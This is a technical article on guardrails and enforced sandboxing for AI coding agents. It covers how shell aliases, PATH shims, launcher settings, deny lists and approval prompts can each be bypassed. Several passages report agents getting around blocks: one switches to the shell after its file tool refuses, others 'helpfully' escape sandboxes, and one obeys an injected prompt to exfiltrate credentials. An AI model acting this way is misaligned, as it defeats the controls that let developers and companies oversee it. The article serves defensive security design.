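# Guardrails and enforced confinement for AI coding agents: what shell wrappers, aliases and device management leave uncovered

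## What separates a guardrail from enforced confinement

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI or GitHub Copilot CLI, is a program in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands for a developer. Coding agents commonly run on the developer's laptop because the code and build tools are already there. Companies that allow this often ask that the agent run in a sandbox, which restricts a process and its children to specified files, network destinations and system functions. Some companies instruct developers to use one, some install a shell alias or wrapper script, and some push a setting through mobile device management (MDM), the system a company uses to install software and settings on its laptops.

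On one developer's laptop, the coding agent runs as an ordinary program under the developer's own account, so it can open any file the developer can. That includes the SSH keys in the home directory and the files where cloud tools keep their tokens, which are strings that a service accepts as proof of identity and permission. The company has told everyone to start the agent in a sandbox. Its setup script makes this easier by adding an alias, which is text that the shell alone substitutes for a command name, so that typing the agent's name starts the sandboxed version.

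This arrangement is common. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents with operating systems and observes that whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority, whether it was prompted by the user, a web page or a downloaded extension. Nav, Norway's labour and welfare administration, has around 700 developers with Copilot licences, and its agents work on laptops with real credentials. Nav's *Your sandbox confines the process, not the token* (2026) reports that of the 163 developers who answered a survey in March 2026, twelve used no AI coding tool and three quarters used two or more. A rule about how to start "the agent" therefore has to cover several programs on many of these machines.

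A guardrail, such as the alias on the laptop, is a check or redirection that takes effect only if the launch or command passes through it. Confinement is a limit that the operating system, a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or a remote service applies to a process whatever command it runs. The sandbox behind the alias is confinement if the operating system enforces it, but "our agents are sandboxed" is true only of the launches that went through the alias. Confinement once had a narrower meaning. The glossary of a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder defines it as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them. Here the word also covers limits on what a process can write or run.

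Computer security researchers drew much the same distinction half a century ago. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, complained that the designers of commercial systems had assumed a benign environment and built controls "to contain accidents or errors". Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, went further and excluded "mistake-prevention features" from their definition of protection. They acknowledged that such features may give just enough control that any breach is probably deliberate, but thought it a mistake to claim that a system with nothing more provides any security. The alias closely fits that description. It has the real but limited benefit of helping a developer who would otherwise forget.

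### The reference monitor

Anderson's panel had a harder case in view than a forgetful user. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write programs on it, and some of those people might be hostile. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference that a program makes to data, to a device or to another program against a list of what is authorised. One can draw the list as a matrix, with users and programs down the side, the things they may want to reach along the top, and the permitted operations, such as reading or writing, in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that do the checking:

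- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism that governs it, the checks are worthless.
- It must always be invoked. If the system suspends checking for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Without that, nobody can know that the checks work correctly in all cases.

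The report applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register resembled a good monitor because it kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system's supervisor to read or write a disk, and most of the supervisor ran with the register's check suspended. Anderson added that if the supervisor counted as the monitor, then the monitor was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too large to analyze completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

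The clause about suspended checks applies directly to today's agents. *How we contain Claude across products*, by Claude Code's maker Anthropic, describes a sandbox with a privileged process outside it that decides, for each command, whether to enforce the limits. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox. By Anderson's reasoning, the security apparatus includes the outer process and whatever influences its decisions, including the user who gives approval.

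Li and colleagues apply the three requirements to agents. They call the second one "non-bypassable", meaning that the control is invoked on every access it is meant to govern, whatever route the access takes. In their audit, rules written into an agent's prompt fail all three requirements because the model may not follow them, injected text shares the same input and can override them, and nobody can verify their effect in advance. Moving the check out of the model and into ordinary code is necessary but not sufficient, since such a check is "non-bypassable only for the path it covers".

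Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in containers without internet access. In one set of runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which shows what the software blocks whatever a model would choose. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project directory, even in the mode that skips approvals. In the same mode, a shell command could write there under all three products, because the check covered only the file tool and not the whole process. When a real model made the decisions, Gemini CLI's agent completed the write through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Five runs are few (the 95% interval reaches down to 0.57), and they cover one version of one product with one model. The scripted result does not have this sampling uncertainty, though a new release could change it.

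Network access showed the same pattern. The built-in web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which host they were about to contact, but a shell command reached an internal host under all three products. In their audit, Li and colleagues mark hooks, small programs that intercept an agent's tool calls, as non-bypassable. These experiments suggest that the label holds only for the calls a hook intercepts.

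The same team found that each agent could write to its own settings file when running in the mode that skips approvals. They did not show that the product then adopts the change, so the finding is only a warning sign. To guard against such tampering, Nav's sandbox reads a project's policy from the last commit in version control and ignores the copy on disk. It also blocks writes to the policy file, though on Linux only if an additional component called bubblewrap is present.

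The requirement that the mechanism be small is also hard for confinement to meet. Li and colleagues give a host sandbox full marks on all three criteria, but by "verifiable" they mean that the policy can be checked in advance. Anderson asked whether the whole mechanism could be tested exhaustively, and the kernels of today's laptops are many times larger than the supervisor he rejected. A kernel sandbox is better evidence of a boundary than an alias is, but it is not proof in his sense. Somewhat reassuringly, Anthropic found that the hypervisor and kernel filters in its products had been dependable, and that the part that failed was a network proxy it had written itself.

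### Complete mediation and least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection, offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. Two matter most here. One is complete mediation, the principle that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". It is close to Anderson's second requirement, and Saltzer and Schroeder draw two consequences from it that are easy to miss.

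One requirement of enforced confinement is a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. A laptop's ordinary file permissions are poor at this because the operating system checks which account is running the program each time it opens a file, and the developer and the agent share an account. A sandbox attaches the limits to a process instead, so the developer's editor can read a key that the agent's process cannot.

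The other consequence is that mediation has to cover initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. Several agent products have been weak at start-up. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported vulnerabilities in Claude Code to Anthropic, and three of them involved code that ran before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a project's settings and ran a command defined there before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by delaying reading the settings until the user has said yes.

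Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. An agent that repairs a failing test needs the project directory, the build tools and perhaps a package registry. On our laptop, it can access the whole home directory, including every token in it. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the safe default for coding agents in general is no access, but that they routinely have access to the user's files, credentials and network when they begin to read untrusted text.

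A sandbox can satisfy one of the two principles without the other, by checking every access but still permitting too much. The configuration file that Nav's tool generates includes a warning that access to the Docker socket, which many builds need, is "effectively root on the host". Restricting a process also doesn't reduce the authority of a token it holds. Nav points out that a confined agent with a valid GitHub token can push to the main branch without breaking any sandbox rule.

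### Three parties

How much a gap matters depends on who is likely to come upon it. Anthropic sorts the risks of agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. For the laptop this gives an agent that errs, an agent that somebody else steers by prompt injection, and a developer who wants the control gone. (Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data and that makes it follow someone else's instructions.)

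An agent that misreads its task may delete the wrong directory, and a guardrail on the usual route will catch many such mistakes. Other errors are more persistent. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task, and it expects more capable models to make fewer plain mistakes but find more unexpected routes to a goal. The Gemini CLI runs were a mild example, in which no attacker was involved and the model switched to another tool after one refused. Nav's refusals are worded to discourage this. When its guard on Git commands blocks a push, the message explains why and names the kind of push that is allowed, because an agent that meets an unexplained block tends to try again or go around it. This is sensible, but it depends on the model's cooperation.

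Nav calls its guard a best-effort command filter. If injected text tells an agent to merge a pull request, the guard stops it as long as the agent doesn't try to get around the guard. A company cannot count on that, because whoever writes the injected text can also tell the agent to try.

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee what looked like an everyday request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Its setup steps included reading the employee's cloud credentials and sending them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the employee, a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes would not have caught this. Anthropic concluded that only controls on the environment could have reliably prevented it, by limiting outgoing traffic and keeping the credentials outside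 the files the agent could reach.

The third party is in a different position, because the developer has legitimate use of the laptop and owns the start-up file that contains the alias. Anderson's malicious user likewise had legitimate access to the machine. Few developers are malicious. More often, they bypass the sandbox because a build fails inside it and a deadline is close. By default, Nav's sandbox blocks the install scripts that some packages rely on and turns off commit signing. Such friction is why Saltzer and Schroeder included "psychological acceptability" among their principles, arguing that protection has to be easy enough for people to apply routinely and correctly. A guardrail in the developer's own files cannot stop a developer who has decided to bypass it.

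### Leaving the sandbox and starting outside it

Asking whether a sandbox is secure can mean asking whether a process inside it can get out, or whether the agent can be started outside it. The answers depend on different mechanisms, so even good evidence about one question doesn't help answer the other.

Nav's *cplt* sandbox shows how much they can differ. It runs Copilot CLI and several other agents under limits that the kernel enforces, using Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock with seccomp on Linux. The kernel blocks reads of SSH keys and the main cloud credential directories. The restrictions apply to the agent and every process it starts, including shell commands, Python scripts and test runners. The design is strong at keeping the agent inside the sandbox, with some documented exceptions. On Linux the agent can still write to a repository's Git configuration. It can also change VS Code's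 task files, which Nav lists as a known risk. The agent's process stays inside the sandbox, but an editor outside it may later act on what the agent wrote.

The answer to the second question depends on how the sandbox is started. By default, a developer starts it by typing "cplt". For developers who prefer to keep typing "copilot", an installer adds an alias to the shell's start-up file. Nav chose an alias because both programs install into the same directory, where only one file can be named "copilot". The real program therefore stays on the PATH, the ordered list of directories searched when a command is given by name alone, and the sandbox needs it there to find and wrap it. The alias only redirects a command that someone types into a shell that has loaded it. If an editor or background service launches "copilot" without going through such a shell, the ordinary program runs with the developer's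 full authority. The kernel's limits don't apply to it because it was not started inside the sandbox.

Such a launch is also hard to notice, because an agent that starts outside its sandbox still works well and may work better than one inside it. Saltzer and Schroeder remarked that errors that open unwanted access paths do not show up in normal use, since normal use does not exercise those paths.

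With an agent that is already confined, the risk is mainly that it will get out, whether through its own error or by following injected text. The developer starts the agent, so they can run it outside confinement from the beginning. Even an honest developer can do this by accident, in a new terminal or a second tool, and then no boundary limits what an injected prompt can make the agent do.

Nav answered the second question mainly through distribution. It builds cplt into the package through which most of its developers get their agents, so agents start in the sandbox by default, and it credits this with doing "more work than any rule in the config". That seems right for developers who forget to use the sandbox. It leaves open what happens when somebody installs an agent separately, and a determined person can still decline the default.

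In some products the second question comes up again after the session has begun. GitHub (2026) put local sandboxes for Copilot into public preview in June 2026. A user turns sandboxing on within a session, and it restricts the shell commands that Copilot starts. GitHub described isolating the wider command-line program as a later step. According to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, the Copilot app and Copilot CLI keep separate settings, so changing one does not affect the other. Enterprises can enforce a policy centrally through MDM. Without one, a developer on our laptop could have a confined agent in the terminal and an unconfined one from the same vendor in the next window.

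Claude Code's outer process decides for each command whether to grant an exception to confinement. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and nothing outside it could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent's control loop outside because Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, but it kept running code inside.

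## How aliases and wrapper scripts intercept a command, and which launches they miss

When a developer types "copilot" in a terminal, the shell looks up which program the name refers to. An alias changes the name before the lookup. A wrapper is a script or program that sets something up and then starts the real program, and it can sit where the lookup will find it. Neither affects a launch that doesn't involve the lookup, so their coverage depends on the launch route, which is the way an agent process starts, such as from a terminal, an editor or a background service.

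### How a shell finds a program

The two shells that matter most here are zsh, the default on macOS, and Bash, which is common on Linux. Both largely follow POSIX, a standard for Unix-like systems, and both handle a typed name in four steps:

1. The shell compares the first word of the command with its aliases. If one matches, the shell replaces the word and carries on reading as if the developer had typed the replacement.
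2. It looks for a function of that name, which is a group of commands that the shell holds in memory.
3. It looks for a built-in, a command that the shell carries out itself, such as changing directory.
4. It goes through the directories on the PATH in order and runs the first executable file with that name.

GNU's *Command Search and Execution*, part of the Bash manual, and Zsh's *Command Execution* (2022) give the same order for the last three steps. The Open Group's *Shell Command Language* (2024), the POSIX text, puts a few special built-ins ahead of functions, but this doesn't affect a name like "copilot".

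The shell searches functions, built-ins and the PATH only for command names without a slash. It treats a name with a slash as the path to a file and runs that file directly. Bash aliases do not apply either, because alias names cannot contain a slash, according to GNU's *Aliases*.

With Nav's alias, the shell first replaces "copilot" with "cplt". It finds no function or built-in called "cplt", so it searches the PATH and starts Nav's sandbox program. That program then searches the PATH for "copilot" and starts it under limits enforced by the kernel. This second search finds the real copilot instead of leading back to cplt because cplt is not a shell and doesn't apply the alias.

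Other programs can start an agent without a shell. According to *exec(3p)*, the Linux manual page for the functions that do this, a program can supply either a file's location, which the system uses unchanged, or a bare name, which the functions look up on the PATH. The first three steps do not happen here. An editor that starts an agent this way may find a wrapper on the PATH, but no alias will affect it.

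Bash stores the location of each program it finds and searches the PATH again only for names it has not stored. The Open Group permits this as long as the PATH stays the same and the file at the stored location still works. If a developer has already run the agent in an open terminal when the company installs a wrapper in an earlier PATH directory, that terminal may keep starting the original program until the developer opens a new terminal.

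### Which shells have the alias

An alias exists in the memory of one running shell. The Open Group's *alias* (2024) limits its effect to the shell that defined it and that shell's subshells, which are copies the shell makes of itself to run part of a command. Programs the shell starts do not receive the alias, and neither do shells that start separately. Each new shell must therefore define the alias again by reading a start-up file.

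Which startup files a shell reads depends on how it was started. An interactive shell takes commands from a person, while a non-interactive one typically runs a script. A login shell is usually the first shell of a session. The following table simplifies the rules given by GNU and Zsh's *Files*. For zsh, each name in the table stands for a system-wide file in /etc, which is read first, and the user's own file.

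| Kind of shell | Bash reads | zsh reads |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive login shell | /etc/profile, then the first readable file among ~/.bash_profile, ~/.bash_login and ~/.profile | zshenv, zprofile, zshrc, zlogin |
| Other interactive shell | ~/.bashrc | zshenv, zshrc |
| Non-interactive shell running a script | Only a file that the variable BASH_ENV names, if someone has set it | zshenv |

Nav's installer writes its line to ~/.zshrc for zsh and ~/.bashrc for Bash. Every interactive zsh normally reads ~/.zshrc. An interactive Bash login shell reads ~/.bashrc only if one of its own start-up files calls it. GNU describes this call as typical, but it depends on the developer's account setup.

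Bash scripts do not use the alias, for two reasons. Bash does not read ~/.bashrc when it runs a script, and a non-interactive Bash ignores aliases unless someone has turned on an option to expand them. When Bash detects that a remote-access service such as SSH has started it to run a command, it does read ~/.bashrc and load the alias, but it still does not use the alias by default.

In zsh only the first reason applies. Zsh expands aliases by default in every mode, so a zsh script lacks the alias only because it does not read .zshrc. Defining the alias in .zshenv would make it available to zsh scripts too, but not to scripts in other shells. The zsh documentation recommends .zshrc for aliases and .zshenv for the search path.

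This limit is deliberate, because the standard's developers, according to the Open Group, saw aliases as mainly useful to interactive users and thought they should not normally affect scripts. Historical versions of KornShell, on which the standard based its aliases, could export them to scripts, but POSIX permits this only as an explicit extension. A company that uses an alias to start a sandbox is therefore relying on a feature designed not to affect most automated launches.

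Each family of shells also needs its own setup. Fish does not read Bash or zsh startup files, so Nav puts a differently worded line in a separate file in fish's configuration directory. The installer edits only the file for the shell it detects, so a developer who uses zsh in the terminal and fish in an editor's terminal panel would need to set up both. On Windows, PowerShell's profile has no effect on a Bash shell on the same machine. Terminals that were already open lack the alias until the developer restarts the shell or reloads the file.

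GNU recommends functions over aliases for almost every purpose. Bash doesn't expand aliases in scripts by default, but a function would work there if the script's shell loaded its definition. A function would not intercept launches that don't go through a shell.

### What a PATH shim covers

A shim is a wrapper with the same name as the real program, placed where the system will find it first. When the developer types the usual name, the shell reaches the fourth step, finds the shim and stops searching. The shim runs its own code and then starts the real program.

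The shim covers many launches that an alias misses, because programs can find it through PATH without loading an alias. PATH is an environment variable, a named value that a process normally passes to the programs it starts. A script, the fish shell or an editor that looks up "copilot" by name will find the shim if it has inherited a suitable PATH.

The shim intercepts a launch only if the command uses the bare name, the launching process has the shim's directory on its PATH, and no earlier directory on that PATH contains another program of the same name. A shell reads its start-up files in sequence, so a later line can put a new directory ahead of the company's. An administrator can set the PATH in /etc/zshenv, which every zsh reads first, but the user's files are read afterwards and can change it.

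The search also matches only names, so it can find the wrong program. Nav does not let cplt look for the Pi coding agent automatically, because "pi" is so generic that another program may have that name. Two copies of the same program can also conflict. Nav's instructions cover a machine with one copy of cplt from the Homebrew package manager and another built manually. The order of the PATH decides which copy runs, and the developer may have to change it to get the newer one. PATH order can likewise decide whether an agent or its shim runs.

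### Processes that Claude Code starts itself

Some organisations require every process on a workstation to start through a launcher that applies a sandbox, network controls or credentials. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code behind a corporate launcher* explains why a launcher that wraps "claude" on the PATH cannot meet this requirement. Claude Code starts some additional processes from its own program file. It already has the file's location, so it does not look up the name "claude", and the wrapper does not run for those processes.

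One of these processes is a background service that hosts sessions after the developer has moved on. Claude Code lists these sessions in a screen called agent view, and the service keeps a few standby sessions ready for it. The service also restarts sessions after a crash or an update. A developer could start Claude Code through the shim and later open a background session that had not gone through it.

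Anthropic's remedy is the CLAUDE_CODE_PROCESS_WRAPPER setting. An administrator sets it to the launcher's path, and Claude Code then runs the launcher each time it starts one of its own processes, passing the full command as arguments. The setting covers the on-demand background service, sessions in agent view, restarted sessions, and the relaunch that completes an update. Versions before 2.1.208 ignore it and start everything without the launcher.

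Anthropic tells administrators to put the setting in a settings file. Setting it in a terminal isn't enough, because the background service starts on demand, outlives the shell, and never rereads the shell's profile. Managed settings, which an administrator controls, override other values, so a user cannot direct these processes to a different launcher. Claude Code ignores the setting in a project's files, because otherwise a repository's author could choose the program that launches every Claude Code process on the machine.

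The launcher must end with exec, a system operation that replaces the launcher with Claude Code in the same process. If it starts Claude Code as a child process and exits, the background service can no longer track the session. The launcher has about three seconds to finish, since opening a background session can run it twice before the developer sees any output.

The launcher must also pass on every environment variable it inherits, because session tokens and the choice of model are passed through those variables. By default, Nav's cplt removes variables that are not on an approved list, a common precaution to keep credentials away from the agent. It would therefore be unsuitable as this launcher, although it can sandbox a Claude Code session that a developer starts directly.

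If the launcher cannot run, Claude Code refuses to start the process, which is the right behaviour for a security control. On Windows, which lacks the exec operation, Claude Code ignores the launcher setting and keeps working, with only a warning in the debug log. Anthropic advises companies to count Windows machines as unwrapped when they plan a rollout.

Even on macOS and Linux, three processes start outside the launcher:

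- A background service that someone has installed with the operating system. On macOS launchd starts it, and on Linux systemd does, from a file that describes the service. The sessions it opens do go through the launcher once the service has restarted with the new setting.
- A session that the developer starts in a terminal. It runs in whatever way the developer invoked it, so the company still needs a shim for these sessions.
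- The first process that opens from a claude-cli deep link, which is a link that starts Claude Code from another application. The operating system starts it directly. Its later background processes use the launcher, and a separate setting can stop Claude Code from registering for such links at all.

The shim and the setting therefore complement each other. Claude Code does not use the PATH to start its own processes, so, Anthropic notes, the two launchers will not run one inside the other.

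A rollout also misses sessions and services that are already running. They read the setting only when they start, so they keep launching unwrapped processes until someone restarts them. Where the company cannot restart machines by hand, an old on-demand service keeps running until someone opens a new session, but an installed service always needs a restart. Administrators can check each laptop with Claude Code's status command, which warns if the running service does not match the setting.

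The setting also does not cover the commands the agent runs. A different variable, CLAUDE_CODE_SHELL_PREFIX, wraps shell commands, hooks and the commands that start local tool servers. It passes each command to the wrapper as one string, so a launcher written for one variable does not work for the other.

Anthropic has closed a real gap, and its documentation precisely describes the gaps that remain. But the setting is a guardrail, and any confinement comes from what the launcher sets up. The setting has no effect on a second vendor's agent on the same laptop.

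### An installer and updater that restored the ordinary program

A shim that works when a company installs it can stop working after a routine update. The open-source project claude-sandbox places a shim called "claude" in /usr/local/bin, so that the ordinary command runs Claude Code inside bubblewrap, a Linux sandboxing program.

claude-sandbox's *Relocate the real Claude binary off PATH so the shadow always wins* (2026), a decision record of 12 May, describes how Anthropic's installer defeated this arrangement. The installer put the real program in ~/.local/bin, inside the user's home directory. It also added a line to the shell's start-up file that put that directory at the front of the PATH. From the next shell onwards, "claude" led to the real program. The developer had typed the same command as before and would have received a working agent without a sandbox.

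The record calls this a "sandbox escape", although the agent had started outside the sandbox and had not broken out of it.

The project moved the real program to a directory that is not on the PATH. That left only one "claude" to find, so the order of the directories no longer mattered. Claude Code checks that it is in its usual place, so the shim makes the file appear at its original location inside the sandbox. The project's automated tests cover both steps.

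According to the record, a developer can no longer run the unwrapped program by accident from a normal shell. The relocation supports this claim, which covers only commands typed by mistake, for a fresh installation. But when a new version arrived, Claude Code's automatic updater recreated the file in ~/.local/bin, and the original problem returned. The project fixed this on 14 June 2026, about a month after the first decision, by disabling the updater through managed settings.

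A company that turns off automatic updates has to deliver new versions itself, including those that fix vulnerabilities. Nav made a similar choice for Claude Code sessions inside cplt, partly because a program that updates itself inside a sandbox could leave something behind for later sessions.

Anthropic advises putting a company's shim in a directory earlier on the PATH. Because the installer may add its own line to a start-up file, that directory must still come before ~/.local/bin after every start-up file has run. Anthropic warns against replacing the link in ~/.local/bin with the launcher instead. Automatic updates then leave the file alone, but the installer stops managing it and no longer cleans up old versions. A shim therefore needs a check after each update as well as at installation.

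### Gemini CLI's settings wrapper

Google's *Gemini CLI for the enterprise* uses a wrapper to make Gemini CLI read the company's settings, not to start a sandbox. Those settings can require the agent's tools to run in a Docker container.

The settings file has a standard location, such as /etc/gemini-cli/settings.json on Linux, and its single-value settings override those of the user and the project. An environment variable can point Gemini CLI to another file, and Google acknowledges that a user could set it to avoid their company's configuration. To prevent this, Google suggests a wrapper script or alias that sets the variable to the approved location just before the agent starts.

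Google's example is a shim, a script named "gemini" that an administrator puts in a directory ahead of the real program's on the PATH. The script sets the variable, lists the copies of "gemini" on the PATH, skips the first on the assumption that it is the script itself, and starts the next. Google warns that the example is simple and that some installation methods may need something more robust.

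The wrapper applies only to calls that look up "gemini" by name and find the company's copy first. It misses calls that give a file's location or find a different copy. The documentation's claim that the wrapper makes the company's settings "significantly more difficult" to bypass is therefore consistent with how a PATH search works, but its claim that the settings will load "no matter how the user calls" the command is not. An alias covers even fewer calls than the wrapper.

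Bypassing this wrapper is less serious than bypassing cplt's alias. If an editor starts Gemini CLI without the script, the agent still reads the company's settings from the standard location unless someone has changed the variable.

For Windows, Google offers a line in the PowerShell profile that sets the same variable. This is weaker than the script, which sets the value at each launch. The profile sets it only when PowerShell opens, and programs started from the desktop or another shell do not read the profile.

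### Nav's alias and command guards

Nav's cplt uses an alias to put the agent in the sandbox and shims to check some of what it does there. A failure of the alias has very different consequences from a failure of the shims.

The alias installer adds one line to the shell's start-up file, reports what it did, and can run again without adding the line twice. For zsh and Bash, the line gets the current alias from cplt each time a shell opens. Nav compares this approach with that of ordinary developer tools such as direnv, which changes environment variables as a developer moves between directories. The comparison is apt because these tools also depend on a line in the start-up file.

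Nav also suggests aliases for other programs, including "npm", the JavaScript package manager. A developer who types "npm" in a configured shell gets the sandboxed version, but a build script that calls npm starts the ordinary program, for the reasons given above. The comment beside one example, "sandboxed npm for every invocation", is therefore an overstatement. This is a significant gap for package managers because other tools call them so often.

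cplt guards git and gh, GitHub's command-line client, by placing shims with those names on the PATH. Aliases in the developer's start-up file could miss an agent's commands, since agents may run commands through non-interactive shells or without a shell. The shims block merges, releases, repository deletion and about sixty other gh subcommands, along with any subcommand GitHub adds later that is not yet on Nav's list. They also block pushes to the default branch and forced pushes to any branch.

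Nav's documentation for cplt lists three layers of protection and whether each can be bypassed. The entry is "no" for the kernel sandbox, "no" within the sandbox for the network proxy, and "soft barrier" for the command guards. Nav explains that the real git program remains in place, so calling it by its path bypasses the guard. Nav relies on branch protection, a rule the server applies to every push, to stop an agent that is trying to get past the guards.

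This is a better use of a shim than the launch alias because the guard runs inside confinement. If a git command bypasses the guard, it skips one check, but the kernel still limits the agent's access to files and network ports, whereas an agent launched without the alias runs without those limits.

A company should still confirm that the guards are on, because Nav describes them as optional in its README. In its September 2026 article, Nav says that both guards now block by default, whereas previously the gh guard blocked commands and the git guard only warned. Nav made the change because the guard that only warned covered the operation that could do more damage. The choice between warning and blocking is still set on the developer's machine, and Nav is unsure it belongs there.

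cplt has no Windows version, so neither the alias nor the guards cover an agent that runs directly on Windows. Developers on Windows can use cplt inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which behaves as an ordinary Linux installation. This does not cover an agent started from PowerShell on the same laptop.

### Coverage by launch route

The table below uses the lookup rules and Anthropic's documentation to show which of the main launch routes reach an alias, shim or launcher. "Yes" means that the launch reaches it, but whether the agent is then confined depends on what the alias, shim or launcher contains. The last column applies only to Claude Code version 2.1.208 or later on macOS or Linux, with the setting loaded. The row for editor extensions gives conditions because extensions start agents in different ways.

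| Launch route | Alias | PATH shim | Process-wrapper setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal with the configured shell | Yes, for the bare name | Yes, for the bare name, if the shim comes first on the PATH | No for the session itself; yes for background processes that Claude Code starts from it |
| Terminal with another shell | Only if that shell has its own definition | Yes, on the same conditions | As above |
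| Script | Normally no | Yes, if it uses the bare name and its PATH puts the shim first | As above |
| Editor extension | Only if it enters the bare name in a configured interactive shell | Only if it searches by name and its PATH puts the shim first | No for a process the extension starts; yes for later background processes |
| Background service that Claude Code starts on demand | No | No | Yes, including the sessions it hosts |
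| Background service installed with the operating system | No | No | No for the service; yes for its sessions after a restart |
| Deep link | No | No | No for the first process; yes for later background processes |
| Second installed copy | Yes, if the developer types the aliased name in a configured shell | Only if the shim comes before that copy on the PATH | Only for background processes, and only if that copy is recent enough and reads the same settings |

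## Checks on command text and requests for approval

A coding agent's own program checks the model's requests, however the agent was launched. Allow and deny lists, hooks, approval prompts and classifiers all work at this point, before a command reaches the shell. They are guardrails because they check only the requests that pass through the agent's program, and do so largely by how the model has written them.

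### One command from the model to the shell

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to check that a project still works. The model cannot run anything itself. It produces a tool call, a structured request that here names the Bash tool and contains the text "npm test". Anthropic's documentation on permissions describes what happens next:

1. Any hooks that the developer or an administrator has registered run first. Each can block the tool call, force a prompt or ask to skip one.
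2. Claude Code splits a compound command into its parts and removes certain prefixes, such as a time limit. It compares each part with the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and the first match decides.
3. If no rule matches, the permission mode usually decides. Manual mode shows the developer the command and asks for approval, except for a built-in set of read-only commands. Auto mode sends the command to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block it.
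4. If the command passes, the shell receives the text and acts on it.

The shell finds npm as described in the previous section. npm then looks up the script named "test" in a project file and runs it. The script usually starts a test runner, which loads the project's test files and the libraries they use. What the command does on the laptop depends on all those files, but the rules checked only the text "npm test".

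The shell can also change a command's text before any program starts. In "ls *.ts", the rules apply to the text with the asterisk, but the shell then replaces the pattern with the names of matching files. Claude Code handles some of this by asking for approval when it cannot fully parse a command or when the command is longer than 10,000 characters. *Draw the Line* (2026), an essay by the developer of the coding agent Acolyte, points out that a program that passes text to Bash cannot predict what Bash will do with it without reimplementing the shell's parser.

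Even a perfect parser would not solve the problem with "npm test", because npm is a permitted program that runs other code. The same is true of interpreters such as Python and Node. Anthropic says that a rule against reading a file covers Claude Code's own file tools and the shell commands it recognises, such as "cat", but not a Python or Node script that opens the file itself. The University of Vermont gives the same warning in its guidance on Claude Code.

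### Deny lists and hooks

A deny list specifies what an agent must not do and leaves everything else to other checks. In Claude Code, a deny rule overrides any allow rule, however specific, but it matches only the forms of a command that its author foresaw. Anthropic says that such a rule covers the form Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) examined 1,709 deny lists from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% did not fully block the operations they were meant to stop.

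System administrators had this problem long before coding agents existed. On Unix-like systems, sudo lets chosen users run commands as another account, often the unrestricted root account. An administrator can allow every command except a few, such as the shells. Arch Linux's copy of the sudo manual, *SUDOERS(5)*, calls this "generally not effective" and says to treat such restrictions as "advisory at best". It adds that once sudo has started a program, that program is free to run others.

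Whenever a permitted program tries to start another, sudo can also check the new program against the rules before it runs. This is closer to complete mediation than checking only the original command, but according to the manual, it cannot stop a shell from reading or writing sensitive files directly. Preventing that requires restrictions on file access.

In Manual mode, the developer still gets a prompt for a command that the agent's deny list misses, unless an allow rule covers it, so gaps in the deny list matter most where allow rules are broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line program allowed any shell command. Another 43% had allow rules for interpreters that were "essentially equivalent in practice". A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

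Hooks can inspect the full command text, which gives a company more room to write its own logic. They cannot loosen the rules, because Claude Code still applies deny and ask rules after a hook returns "allow". Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, describes the same order. An extension called a mod, however, can approve a call that a deny rule blocks if the machine has neither managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) therefore advises treating an installed mod as part of the permission system.

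### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every write, shell command and network access. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each as the number grew, an effect it calls approval fatigue. Plaskett (2026) also names user fatigue as a major concern in *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, a review of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. A hurried answer can also affect later sessions in the same repository. For example, if the developer chooses "don't ask again" for "npm test", Claude Code saves that choice as a rule.

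Most permission requests are harmless and even a careful reviewer would approve them, so a high approval rate does not prove inattention. In Anthropic's figures from August 2026, users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, the experiment replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

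The testers worked in an artificial environment, and a developer whose own files are at risk may read more carefully. That could explain a low catch rate overall, but not why the rate fell as the prompts accumulated. The experiment is good evidence that a long series of approvals is a weak control, even if the 13.6% figure does not hold for developers at work.

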